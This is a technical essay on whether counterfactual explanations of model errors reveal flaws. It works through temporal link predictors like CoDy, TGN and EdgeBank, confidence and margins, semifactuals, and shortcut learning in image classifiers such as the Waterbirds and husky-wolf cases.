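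A low success rate can therefore mean that predictions need many deletions, or that the search missed small sets that would have worked. It can also mean that no such set exists, since Qu and colleagues' definition allows for predictions with no counterfactual. If the broad record had no opposing events, its total would be 8, and deleting every event would lower it only to 0, which still means a link. We can't tell from an unsuccessful search which of these explanations is right. Gomm and colleagues report that CoDy does better with more rounds, so some of its failures at 300 rounds happened because the search stopped too early.

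### Margin, redundancy and truth

For any prediction of a link by the additive model, a short formula gives the number of deletions needed. Let s be the total, and let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the supporting weights from largest to smallest. The prediction changes after r deletions, where r is the smallest number for which

a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵣ > s

If even the sum of all the supporting weights doesn't exceed s, no deletion works. The total is also the margin, so the answer depends on how large the margin is compared with the individual weights:

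| Weights | Margin | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at +1, two at −1 | 6 | 7 |
| One at +8, two at −1 | 6 | 1 |
| One at +5, nine at −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Thirty at +0.1, twenty-five at −0.1 | 0.5 | 6 |

Redundancy affects how hard a prediction is to overturn, separately from margin. Deleting a single event can overturn a prediction with a wide margin if the prediction depends on that event, while a narrow margin can still take several deletions to cross if each event contributes little.

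As with the mail filter, the calculation doesn't use the true answer. If the link in the broad record never happened, the eight events would all support the same wrong prediction, and it would take seven deletions to overturn it. If the link in the narrow record did happen, one deletion would overturn a correct prediction. Errors will be easier to overturn than correct predictions only if they tend to have narrower margins or less redundant support.

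How hard a prediction is to overturn also depends on which changes are allowed. A prediction that stays the same after many deletions may still change when the model is given an adversarial example, an input altered very slightly to fool it.

### Are errors closer to the turning point?

Researchers have mostly studied this question through confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. For a yes-or-no model whose score is a logit (the logarithm of the odds of "yes"), confidence follows directly from the margin m:

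confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If the totals above were logits, the model would be 99.8% confident about the broad record and 62% confident about the narrow one. Qu and colleagues assume that link predictors produce scores of this kind. With more than two possible answers, the relationship is looser, but low confidence still generally means the model was close to choosing another answer.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that errors tend to have lower confidence than correct predictions. In pairs of one correct prediction and one error, the correct one had the higher confidence 97% of the time for a classifier of handwritten digits, 93% for one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and 87% for one with a hundred classes. Chance would be 50%. Yet the classifiers' average confidence on errors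 was still substantial, at 86%, 80% and 66% respectively.

One of their other classifiers closely resembles the additive model. It judges whether a film review is positive or negative by averaging numerical representations of the words, so each word pushes the score one way or the other. Correct predictions had higher confidence than errors in 82% of pairs, but average confidence on errors was still 74%, so many errors were not close calls even in a model this simple.

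In recent language models the difference is often smaller. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked six models whether a text contained a particular kind of mistake, such as a false fact or a contradiction. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect judgment, the correct one had the higher confidence only 67% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, averaged over five kinds of mistake. One model, gpt-6-sol, reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of all its judgments and 69% of its incorrect ones.

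The difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers can also disappear. *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a 2026 study, tested the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on a special meaning of a word, without supplying the definition. The model's stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones in 62% of pairs. When the word was a common one with a new meaning, the figure fell to 46%, no better than chance. The model presumably relied on the usual meaning, and nothing in the question indicated a different one. Such an error can have a wide margin, and deleting text wouldn't supply the missing definition.

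*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) reports both patterns in one task. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain particles with meanings like "only" or "even". They were generally less confident when they were wrong, but they made some highly confident errors, including on pairs of sentences that look alike although the second doesn't follow from the first. If the models relied on this resemblance, each shared word would add misleading evidence for the same wrong answer, as in the broad record with its true answer reversed.

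Incorrect predictions tend to have lower confidence, but how much lower depends on the model and the task. The claim that they are easier to overturn therefore probably holds in some settings and fails in others, as it did in the link prediction experiment.

### Comparing predictions with equal margins

A difference in margins can produce a large gap in success rates even if correctness has no effect of its own. Suppose a search overturns 60% of predictions with narrow margins and 10% of those with wide margins, whether they are right or wrong, and that 70% of errors but only 20% of correct predictions have narrow margins. The search then overturns 45% of errors (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%) and 20% of correct predictions (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). These invented numbers give a gap much like the one CoDy found for TGN on Messages.

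A researcher could test whether margins explain the real gap by pairing each error with a correct prediction that gives the same answer with nearly the same margin. For both predictions, the search should have a similar number of past events to choose from and run for the same number of rounds. Gomm and colleagues report no margins for either group, but the data would be easy to collect because CoDy already divides by the margin when it scores a deletion.

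If errors were still easier to overturn, their support would probably be concentrated in fewer events, which would fit the view that a network's errors come from misinterpreting a few events. If the gap disappeared, errors would be easy to overturn because the other answer had scored almost as high. The ease claim would still be true, but it would give the bridge claim little support. A developer can see from the score alone that a prediction was close, and a close prediction doesn't necessarily involve a misleading event.

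Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, made a related comparison with language models. The model gpt-4.1-mini answered 532 factual yes-or-no questions and reported its confidence in each answer. It got 36% wrong, and more than half of those errors came with high confidence. From the answers with a reported confidence of at least 0.8, Okutomi compared 40 correct answers with 40 incorrect ones.

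Okutomi then gave these questions to three other language models, added a little random noise to the numbers that represent the words, and measured how far the models' internal states moved. If confident errors were fragile, the states should have moved further for the questions that gpt-4.1-mini got wrong. Okutomi found no clear difference in any of the three models. In one, the average movement was 16.8 for the correct group and 17.1 for the wrong group, and the uncertainty range for the difference easily included zero. Rewording the questions didn't reveal a clear difference either, though Okutomi tried this on only two models, with 12 questions from each group.

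This suggests that a confident error can be as stable as a confident correct answer. But the evidence is weak because the groups were small and based on a different model's answers, so the tested models may have been able to answer some of the "wrong" questions correctly. Movement inside a model also doesn't necessarily change its answer.

### Explaining what would not change

Counterfactual explanations work poorly for predictions with a lot of redundant support. For the broad record, the explanation would be "if these seven events had not happened, the model would not have predicted a link", which is long and gives no reason for choosing those seven over another seven. A semifactual explanation describes a change that leaves the prediction as it is, such as "even if six of the eight supporting events were missing, the model would still predict a link". This is shorter and shows how well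 supported the prediction is. The two remaining events are one of the 28 pairs that guarantee the prediction.

The narrow record has no semifactual of this kind. Deleting any of its nine opposing events leaves the prediction unchanged, but that is expected because those events count against it. The prediction does change if its only supporting event is deleted, so the counterfactual is the useful explanation for this record.

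Researchers have used semifactuals to explain predictions since the early 2000s. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) extended them to neural networks, using a network that generates new examples. In a later study, Kenny and Huang argued that semifactuals are more useful to people after a good outcome and counterfactuals after a bad one. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision, while one who got a loan may want to know how much more she could have borrowed. But a good outcome for the applicant can come from an incorrect prediction, as when a lender's model approves someone who will never repay.

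Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, point out that a semifactual alone doesn't explain why the prediction would hold. For example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. The semifactual is that he would have been approved even if he had asked for $65,000. Their method adds the feature that makes this possible, his fair credit score. To find it, the method raises the loan amount step by step and measures how much each feature contributes to the approval. As the loan amount's contribution falls, the method looks for the feature whose contribution rises most. When they examined about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight earlier methods, 89% followed this pattern, although none of those methods was designed to look for it.

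Fifteen people then compared the two versions in loan scenarios. They judged the fuller explanation more useful in 69% of choices about approved loans and 80% of choices about refused ones. The study did not test whether the fuller explanation helped them understand the model better.

A semifactual can also mislead. The psychologists McCloy and Byrne found in 2002 that thinking "even if" weakens people's sense that one thing caused another. This helps when the feature has little influence, but the amount does matter in Mark's case, because he would have been refused at $70,000. The risk is greater with redundant evidence. Someone who reads that the prediction would stand if any single one of the eight events were removed may conclude that none of them matters. Including the evidence that would still support the prediction, as Aryal and Keane do, makes this mistake less likely.

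Semifactuals are also useful when redundant evidence supports an error. If the broad record's prediction had been wrong, a developer might find one misleading event, correct how the model treats it, and expect the error to go away. The semifactual would show her that the model would make the same error even without six of the eight events, so she needs to look for what the events have in common.

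## Link predictors that lean on repeated past events

Gomm and colleagues expect explanations of errors to reveal a model's biases. In link prediction, one possible bias is reliance on repeated events. People mostly write to those they have written to before, so a model can score well by predicting that past interactions will recur, even if it has learned nothing about when or why people interact.

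### A predictor that only remembers

In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a model called EdgeBank to test how well memory alone can predict links. It keeps a list of every pair that has interacted, and predicts links for all pairs on the list and no others. It needs no training. A second version lists only pairs that interacted within a recent window as long as the test period.

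EdgeBank can go wrong in two ways. It misses a link between two members who have never interacted before, and it wrongly predicts a link between two who have interacted before but don't this time.

How often each happens in a test depends on the false links, the ones that did not occur and that testers mix with the real ones. The usual method takes a real link, keeps the sender and the time, and picks a new recipient at random. In a network of thousands, two members paired at random have rarely interacted, so EdgeBank rejects nearly all such links. Poursafaei and colleagues also tried a harder method, which draws false links from pairs that interacted during the training period but not at the moment in question. These are the average precision scores on two of the datasets that Gomm and colleagues later used:

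| Model | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, past pairs | Messages, random | Messages, past pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBank, full memory | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| EdgeBank, recent window | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| TGN | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| TGAT | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Half of the test links are real, so guessing would score about 0.50. With full memory, EdgeBank drops to that level on Wikipedia and below it on Messages, because every false link is now in its memory while some real ones are not. TGN and TGAT lose between 11 and 19 points. They have learned more than which pairs have linked before, but their high scores against random false links depended a good deal on repetition. Across the five networks in the study, those with results most like EdgeBank's also tended to lose the most, though five is a small sample for a correlation.

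Poursafaei and colleagues found this weakness by changing the false links in the test, without explaining any errors. *Are We Really Measuring Progress?* (2025) lists reliance on deliberately hard false links among the flaws of current evaluation. Pairs that were linked before make up a far larger share of the false links in such a test than of all the links that fail to occur, so the lower score doesn't estimate how often a model would be wrong in use.

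### What later benchmarks found

Predictors that rely on remembered events have remained hard to beat. Pollard (2026) notes in *EdgeReMIND* that every existing method that learns a numerical representation of each member runs out of memory or time on the three largest datasets of a current benchmark. Pollard's model, which mainly remembers past events and learns how to weight them, runs on all of the benchmark's datasets with an ordinary processor.

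*Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (Qarkaxhija and Scholtes, 2026) compares a simple counting model with EdgeBank and published neural results on 16 other datasets. The model has only 9 to 13 learned parameters and counts how popular each member is, whom the sender has contacted before, and whom other senders tend to contact next. It beat EdgeBank on all 16 datasets and had the best score of any method on seven.

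Some of these datasets contain few repeated links, so EdgeBank has no useful history to base its predictions on. The score is the average of 1 divided by the true partner's rank. On four datasets, where each true partner is ranked against 100 false ones, EdgeBank scored 1.96%, or 1/51. A model that rates all 101 candidates equally gets the same score, because ties put the true partner in the middle, at rank 51.

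The counting model's weights also show that repetition can lower a link's score. A sender's past contacts with a candidate raised the candidate's score on all nine datasets from one benchmark but lowered it on five of the seven from the other, which its designers built to limit repetition. The lower scores are what one would expect with films that most people watch only once. An explanation can therefore include an earlier interaction between the same pair either because it raised the score or because it lowered it, and the developer has to check which.

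Much of the advantage neural networks have over plain memory seems to come from using the timing and order of events. In *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?*, Yu and Ha (2026) built a predictor that uses only a few explicit patterns, such as how recently and how regularly a pair has interacted and which partners a sender has just contacted. They measured how often each model ranked a real link above a false one, drawing the false links from the sender's past partners where there were any. On Wikipedia, EdgeBank, which only remembers past links, scored 67%, the pattern-based predictor 89%, and the neural network TGN 92%. On Reddit and LastFM, the pattern-based predictor beat every neural network they tried.

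They then deleted the past event that contributed most to this predictor's score through its most important pattern. On MOOC, a record of students using online course material, and LastFM, a record of people listening to songs, that pattern depends on the last one or two partners. The deletion lowered average precision by 13.4 points on MOOC and 9.6 on LastFM, while deleting a comparable event at random lowered it by 1.5 and 0.4. On Wikipedia and Reddit, where the most important pattern is the timing of a pair's repeated contacts, the same kind of deletion changed average precision by less than half a point. A pair's repeated contacts are probably redundant evidence, so a search that deletes only a few of them would tend to understate how much a model relies on repetition.

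A model may also rely too little on repetition. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025) describes training models on an artificial network in which the same links recur at every step. The models learned to rate the recurring links above links they had never seen, but they did not reproduce the network with consistently high accuracy.

### Repetition and the gap between errors and correct predictions

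In each of Gomm and colleagues' datasets, every event after a pair's first is a repeat, so the share of events that repeat an earlier pair is 1 − (number of different pairs / number of events).

| Dataset | Events | Different pairs | Share of repeats | Events per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Messages | 59,835 | 20,296 | 66% | 2.9 |
| UCI-Forums | 33,720 | 7,089 | 79% | 4.8 |
| Wikipedia | 157,474 | 18,257 | 88% | 8.6 |

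Repetition alone does not explain why errors are easier to overturn, because the gap between errors and correct predictions does not rise or fall steadily with these shares. Forums lies between the other two datasets, yet it is the only one where CoDy, with its spatio-temporal policy, overturned correct predictions more often than errors. More repetition also does not reliably make correct predictions harder to overturn. CoDy overturned TGN's correct predictions at about the same low rate on Messages and Wikipedia, although a pair on Wikipedia has three times as many events on average.

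Three datasets can't rule out a smaller role for repetition. These shares also describe whole records, and Gomm and colleagues don't report how many of the links they explained were repeats. That number would allow a more direct comparison.

EdgeBank relies purely on repetition, so it illustrates how such a predictor would behave in their experiment, which probably explained only links that really occurred. Each of EdgeBank's correct predictions would concern a pair that had interacted before, and deleting all of the pair's earlier events would overturn it. Each of its errors would concern a pair missing from its list of past pairs, and no deletion can add a pair to that list. A search could therefore overturn some of the correct predictions but none of the errors, which is the opposite of the claim that errors are easier to overturn.

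CoDy did overturn many errors by deleting events. If those errors were missed links, the networks were doing something more than remembering.

### A false alarm and a missed link

Two students exchange twelve messages in May while they work on a project, and none after it ends. In September a model wrongly predicts another message between them. If the model works like EdgeBank, the counterfactual explanation consists of all twelve messages, and the developer can see from it that past contact decided the prediction.

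The explanation doesn't show her that the network ignored the summer's silence, because the search can only delete events and a silence isn't one. She could test for this by moving the twelve messages to late August and checking whether the score changes, but CoDy can't move events. As with the student who posted on two forums in one evening, she also needs to know how often the rule is right. Here, that means how often pairs resume contact after three silent months.

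Suppose a student writes to the treasurer of a sports club for the first time, and the model predicted no link. If the model is EdgeBank, deleting past messages cannot change this prediction. With TGN or TGAT, a search might show that the model does predict the message once the student's many messages to two close friends are deleted. This would reveal that the model treats steady contact with a few people as evidence against contact with anyone new. This kind of explanation best supports Gomm and colleagues' view of errors.

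But the search may also find nothing because the network overlooked evidence in the record. For example, most students who wrote to the club's secretary may have written to the treasurer next. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes checked how often the record contains this general kind of evidence. They found that in at least 96% of test cases on every dataset, some sender had already contacted the current sender's latest partner and then moved on to another partner. This was true even on five datasets where the current sender had never done so. The treasurer's popularity might have helped too. *Base3* (2025) points out that EdgeBank can't predict a link between two members who have never met, while a model that tracks popularity can if the recipient is popular enough.

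Neural networks can miss such evidence completely. *TGB-Seq Benchmark* (2025) describes an artificial dataset with a simple pattern in the order of each member's contacts. Nine temporal graph networks all scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. Deleting events that a network doesn't use leaves its prediction unchanged, so the developer's search fails the same way whether the network missed the evidence or the record contained none.

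### Tests that distort the history

It is hard to tell from single explanations whether a network uses the timing of past events at all. Rahman, Modell and Coon (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Temporal Link Prediction through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested this on whole datasets. They trained six networks on real records, then tested each on the real records that followed and on two distorted versions of them. One version shuffles the dates among the events, so the same pairs interact at the wrong times. The other replaces each event with several copies at slightly different times. A network that has learned the timing should do worse on both distorted versions than on the real records.

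These are the average precision scores of the two networks from the CoDy experiment, for members that appeared in training:

| Network | Dataset | Real | Dates shuffled | Events multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | Messages | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| TGN | Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| TGAT | Messages | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| TGAT | Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

All six networks did worse on Messages when the dates were shuffled. On Wikipedia the results were mixed, and Rahman and colleagues' text doesn't match their figures. The text lists TGAT but not TGN among the networks that passed, although TGN's score fell by about ten points and TGAT's by at most one. On LastFM and MOOC, shuffling changed no network's average precision by more than 0.001. Six differently built networks are unlikely to be equally insensitive to time, so the shuffle may have changed little that they could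 detect.

Adding copies of events raised nearly every score. The one clear exception was a network called JODIE, whose score on MOOC fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use link frequency. A simpler explanation is that the copies make the test easier, since most of them come soon after another event between the same pair. The copies count as real links in the distorted record, so predicting them is correct. The higher scores are consistent with the networks relying on repetition, but they don't show that this reliance is a fault.

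Rahman and colleagues give three possible reasons for a failed test: the network ignored the timing, the dataset had no useful timing to learn, or the distortion was too weak. These are difficult to tell apart with real records because nobody knows which past events influenced which later ones.

### Graphs with known causes

In February 2026, Rahman and Coon addressed this in *Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction* by generating records whose causes they knew. Each pair in their artificial networks gets opportunities to interact at random times. At each opportunity, the program checks which interactions occurred within a recent window and adds up their influences on the pair, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The pair interacts if the sum is zero or more. This is nearly the same rule as the additive model in the previous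 section, except that the sum determines what happens instead of what a model predicts.

They also defined a distance between two such programs, based on how often the rules of one are wrong about interactions that the other generates. They trained TGN and JODIE on records from one program, then tested them on later records from the same program and on records from others. TGN's score dropped more the further the test program was from the training program, while JODIE's hardly changed.

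Shuffling the dates gave a similar result. By Rahman and Coon's measure, a shuffled record lay at an average distance of 0.43 from the original program, so the distortion wasn't weak. TGN did clearly worse on all ten shuffled versions, while JODIE again did about the same. Rahman and Coon conclude that TGN is sensitive to the causes and JODIE isn't. However, JODIE had learned so little that it had hardly any accuracy to lose. Its average precision was only 0.56 on the undistorted records, compared with 0.76 for TGN.

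They compared scores and did not test explanations, but their graphs would suit a test of Gomm and colleagues' account of errors. A researcher could run CoDy on TGN's errors and check whether the events it deleted had really influenced the pair, and in which direction. If TGN had treated an event as promoting an interaction when it actually prevented one, the explanation would have revealed that mistake. If TGN had the influence right, the error must have come from something else.

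### Errors that no history could have prevented

Rahman and Coon also tested an oracle, a predictor that uses the program's true rules. It answered only 69% of the questions correctly. One reason is that they picked false links at random from pairs that did not interact at that moment, including some that the rules would have allowed to interact given the opportunity. The oracle could therefore be marked wrong on these pairs even though it applied the rules correctly.

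Chance also affects which links form in real networks. A student may write to a stranger because they sat next to each other that morning, which no record of messages could predict. García-Pérez, Aliakbarisani and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability of missing links in complex networks*, studied mathematical models in which each link forms with a certain probability. They proved that even the best possible method, which ranks pairs by their true probabilities, has limited precision. Their proof concerns links missing from a fixed network, but the reasoning also applies to future links that depend partly on chance. *Predictability of real temporal networks* (2020) estimates a limit for networks that change over time, based on how much uncertainty about the next step remains once the past is known.

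A model could learn the rules behind its data well and still often predict the wrong event. *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (2026) uses generated graphs with known parameters to separate a model's own error from error that no model could avoid. In these graphs, the conditions that reveal most about the true parameters also make the next event hardest to predict.

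Unavoidable errors also tend to be easy to overturn. A perfect model would assign every link its true probability and predict the more likely outcome. If it made 100 predictions with a 60% chance of being right and 100 with a 95% chance, it would make on average 40 errors in the less certain group and 5 in the other. The less certain group would then contain 89% of its errors but only 39% of its correct predictions (60 out of 155). If single events carry about the same weight in both groups, a search would overturn the model's errors more easily than its correct predictions, even though the model has no fault for the explanations to reveal.

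## Image classifiers whose errors point to the background

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. They picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to rely on the snow. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

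Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the husky-wolf classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with explanations and answered again. The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around one input and uses that model to identify the parts of the image that mattered to the prediction.

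| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Explanations clearly helped, but we can't tell how much of the benefit came from explanations of errors, because no group of students saw only the errors or only the correct predictions. Eight of the ten explanations were for correct predictions, and those for wolves in snow would have highlighted the snow too.

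Twelve students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, and they may have got the idea from the two errors. But seeing errors is not always enough. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many mistakes made on a collection of online discussions and still didn't notice serious problems in the data.

Explaining an error can also be reassuring. In another example from the LIME paper, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME traced the error to the fretboard. Both kinds of guitar have one, so the mistake is understandable and doesn't suggest a shortcut like relying on the snow.

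### Why the errors give the shortcut away

Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 photos of wolves and huskies, the background is typical of the animal shown. In the other 50, the conflict images, the background is typical of the other animal. A model that uses only the background classifies the 950 correctly and the 50 incorrectly, so all its errors are conflict images.

Compare it with a model that uses only the animal and also gets 950 right. It fails on one photo in twenty whatever the background, perhaps because the animal is blurred. On average, the two models' results are:

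| | Background model | Animal model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, background agrees | 950 | 902.5 |
| Correct, background conflicts | 0 | 47.5 |
| Error, background agrees | 0 | 47.5 |
| Error, background conflicts | 50 | 2.5 |

The two models are equally accurate. Suppose a developer has one of them, thinks it is equally likely to be either, and looks at a single error without any explanation. The misclassified image is a husky in snow, which is a conflict image. All of the background model's errors are on conflict images, but only one in twenty of the animal model's are, so the odds are now 20 to 1 that she has the background model, a probability of about 95%.

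If she looks at ten correct predictions instead, she will probably learn little. Suppose the background agrees with the animal in all ten. The animal model would produce such a run 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the probability that she has the background model rises only from 50% to 63%. But a single correct prediction for a conflict image, such as a wolf on grass, would rule out the background model. The evidence therefore comes from conflict images, and looking at errors helps because it turns them up even if she doesn't yet suspect the background.

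A faithful explanation could also distinguish the models on correct predictions. For a wolf in snow that both models get right, it would point to the snow for one model and to the wolf for the other. Without the explanation, she learned almost nothing from this photo. With the husky in snow, she was already 95% sure before seeing an explanation. So part of the advantage of errors comes from the model's behavior rather than from the explanation. In this example, the explanation adds more to a correct prediction than to an error.

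In practice, a developer starts with more than two candidate models. The husky in snow may also have unusually pale fur, and the developer would need an explanation, or more photos, to tell whether the fur or the snow caused the error. The students in the husky study were in a similar position, which may be why many more of them mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations.

Swapping the background changes the background model's answer for all 1,000 photos, so its errors are no easier to overturn than its correct predictions. Ease of overturning therefore doesn't explain why its errors are informative.

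Real models also make errors that have nothing to do with the shortcut. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how much this dilutes the errors. Let ρ be the share of images in which the background agrees with the animal, and ε the share of predictions that depart from what the background suggests. The model gets an agreeing image wrong when it departs from the background, and a conflict image wrong when it doesn't. The share of conflict images among its errors is therefore

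(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the model makes 68 errors on 1,000 images, 49 of them on conflict images. Conflict images are then 72% of its errors, about 14 times their share of all images. But if ε is 0.10, the model makes 140 errors, and only 45 of them, or 32%, are on conflict images.

### Training methods that learn from early errors

Several training methods use errors to find images on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, without explaining any prediction. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits colored so that 99% of the images of each digit shared one color. A network trained to name the digit was only 50% accurate on test images where color and digit were unrelated, while a network trained on such images reached 96%. When the task was to name the color, the same correlation did almost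 no harm. The researchers conclude that a network adopts a shortcut only when it is easier to learn than the real task.

The network also learned the shortcut first. Its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, quickly fell to almost zero on images where the color agreed with the digit. The loss on conflict images rose at first and started to fall only after the network had nearly mastered the others.

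Their method trains two networks side by side. The first puts extra emphasis on whatever it already finds easy, so it comes to rely on the shortcut. The second gives each training image the weight

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on that image. If the first network's loss is 3 and the second's is 1, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2. The second network therefore concentrates on images that the first finds hard.

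The first network classified nearly all images correctly when the color agreed with the digit but did little better than chance when they conflicted, so almost all its errors were on conflicting images. When the color agreed with the digit in 99.5% of training images, the second network reached 63% accuracy on test images with unrelated colors, compared with 35% for a network trained the ordinary way. Nam and colleagues also collected photos of six activities in their usual places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested the networks on photos of the same activities elsewhere. Average accuracy was 52% with ordinary training and 63% for the second network.

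When the first network was trained in the usual way, the second did no better on the colored digits than a single ordinary network. The first network had partly learned to recognize the digits, so its losses were less useful for identifying the conflict images.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do use an ordinary network, but they stop its training early. They collect the training images that it gets wrong, then train a new network on data in which these images appear many times. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where about 95% of training images match the bird to its usual background. They report how much more common each group was among the errors than in the training data. Together with the size of each group, this gives approximate numbers of errors:

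| Group | Training images | How much more common among errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land (conflict) | 56 | 15.92× | 49 |
| Landbird on water (conflict) | 184 | 6.97× | 69 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40× | 136 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02× | 4 |

Conflict images made up only 5% of the training images but about 46% of the errors. More than half of the errors were on images of waterbirds on water, where the background suggested the right answer, so a developer who explained one of these errors would find no misleading background. Liu and colleagues think these errors occurred because waterbirds are rare in the training data.

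Their method raised accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on the group of images where ordinary training did worst, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. They then replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and accuracy on the worst group was still 86%. By the counts above, the first network had classified about two-thirds of these replacements correctly. The gain therefore depended on which groups the images came from, and the errors were useful because they came disproportionately from groups where the first network did poorly.

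The errors were less concentrated in some other datasets. In a set of celebrity photos, where the network used gender as a cue to hair color, blond men were ten times as common among the errors as in the whole set. In a language task where the model used negation words as a shortcut, the group with the lowest accuracy was only 2.2 times as common among the errors as in the whole dataset.

The method also depends on someone knowing about the shortcut. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the length of the first training run by using a small set of images with labelled backgrounds. When they chose the settings by overall accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group dropped to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) also found that, without group labels for choosing the settings, *Just Train Twice* improved on ordinary training for only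 one of four datasets, a simple one made from handwritten digits.

Researchers still use early errors with some success. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a network for one pass over the celebrity photos and uses its predictions in place of the missing gender labels. With these predictions, it found parts of an ordinary network that clearly outperformed the whole network on a balanced test. One version of the method in *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) counts an image as a conflict image only if a deliberately biased model gets it wrong and its loss is also unusually high.

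Garg and colleagues sort images into easy and hard branches by whether the network classifies them correctly. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On photos of skin lesions, where colored patches appear mostly beside harmless lesions, the hard branch received only 47% of the harmless lesions without a patch.

They also made heat maps of the areas each branch relied on, for five random images per branch. The easy branches relied on areas that included the water and the colored patches, while the hard branches relied on the birds and the lesions. The easy branches handle the kind of image that the network got right in the first round, so here the shortcut showed up in explanations of easy images.

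All these methods need conflict images to learn from. If the background had agreed with the animal in all 1,000 photos, the background model would have made no errors. *BiasEdit* (2026) edits images to create conflicts when the training data has none.

### Conflict images that the model gets right

With enough training, a large network eventually fits even the training images whose background conflicts with the label, so its early errors on them disappear. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found another way to identify these images. Kumar trained a network fully on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and checked whether the prediction changed. The prediction changed for 71% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

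By this stage the network's loss was close to zero on both kinds of image, so it classified nearly all of them correctly. The predictions that were easy to overturn were therefore mostly correct, but they still pointed to the shortcut because they tended to be for images in which the background conflicted with the bird.

Kumar suggests that the network classifies agreeing images by a shared rule and memorizes conflict images one by one, which makes its predictions for conflict images fragile. A simpler possibility is that a strong blur removes the details of the bird but leaves the colors of the background, so even a network that had properly learned to use both would then rely on the background and change its answer for conflict images. The network relies on the background in both explanations, but only Kumar's implies that it failed to learn what the birds look like.

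The blur test also flagged many images by mistake, since 293 of the 462 images whose prediction changed had agreeing backgrounds. Giving the flagged images more weight in a second round of training still raised accuracy on the worst group from 57% to 81%. Accuracy reached 86% when Kumar used the true groups. These results come from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

### Finding what failures have in common

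A developer with thousands of errors can't study an explanation of each one. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) introduces Barlow, a tool that searches for visual features that failures share. It analyzes one class at a time, using either all images with that label or all images the model assigns that label.

Barlow first passes the images through a separate network, trained to resist small adversarial changes, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognize. It keeps the 20 features that best indicate whether the model under study classified an image correctly, then builds a small decision tree that uses them to predict failure. Each branch of the tree describes a cluster of images, such as purses without a buckle. For each cluster, Barlow reports the share of images that the model gets wrong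 and the share of the class's errors that fall in the cluster. For each feature, it also shows the images in which the feature is strongest, heat maps, and versions of the images that exaggerate the feature.

Singla and colleagues applied Barlow to a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand classes. The classifier got 31% of purses wrong. Among purses with little or no sign of a buckle, it got 42% wrong, and these accounted for 64% of the errors, so the error rate for the other purses was about 21%. For monasteries, the error rate was 25 percentage points higher among images with little greenery. Greenery is common around monasteries but isn't a defining feature of them.

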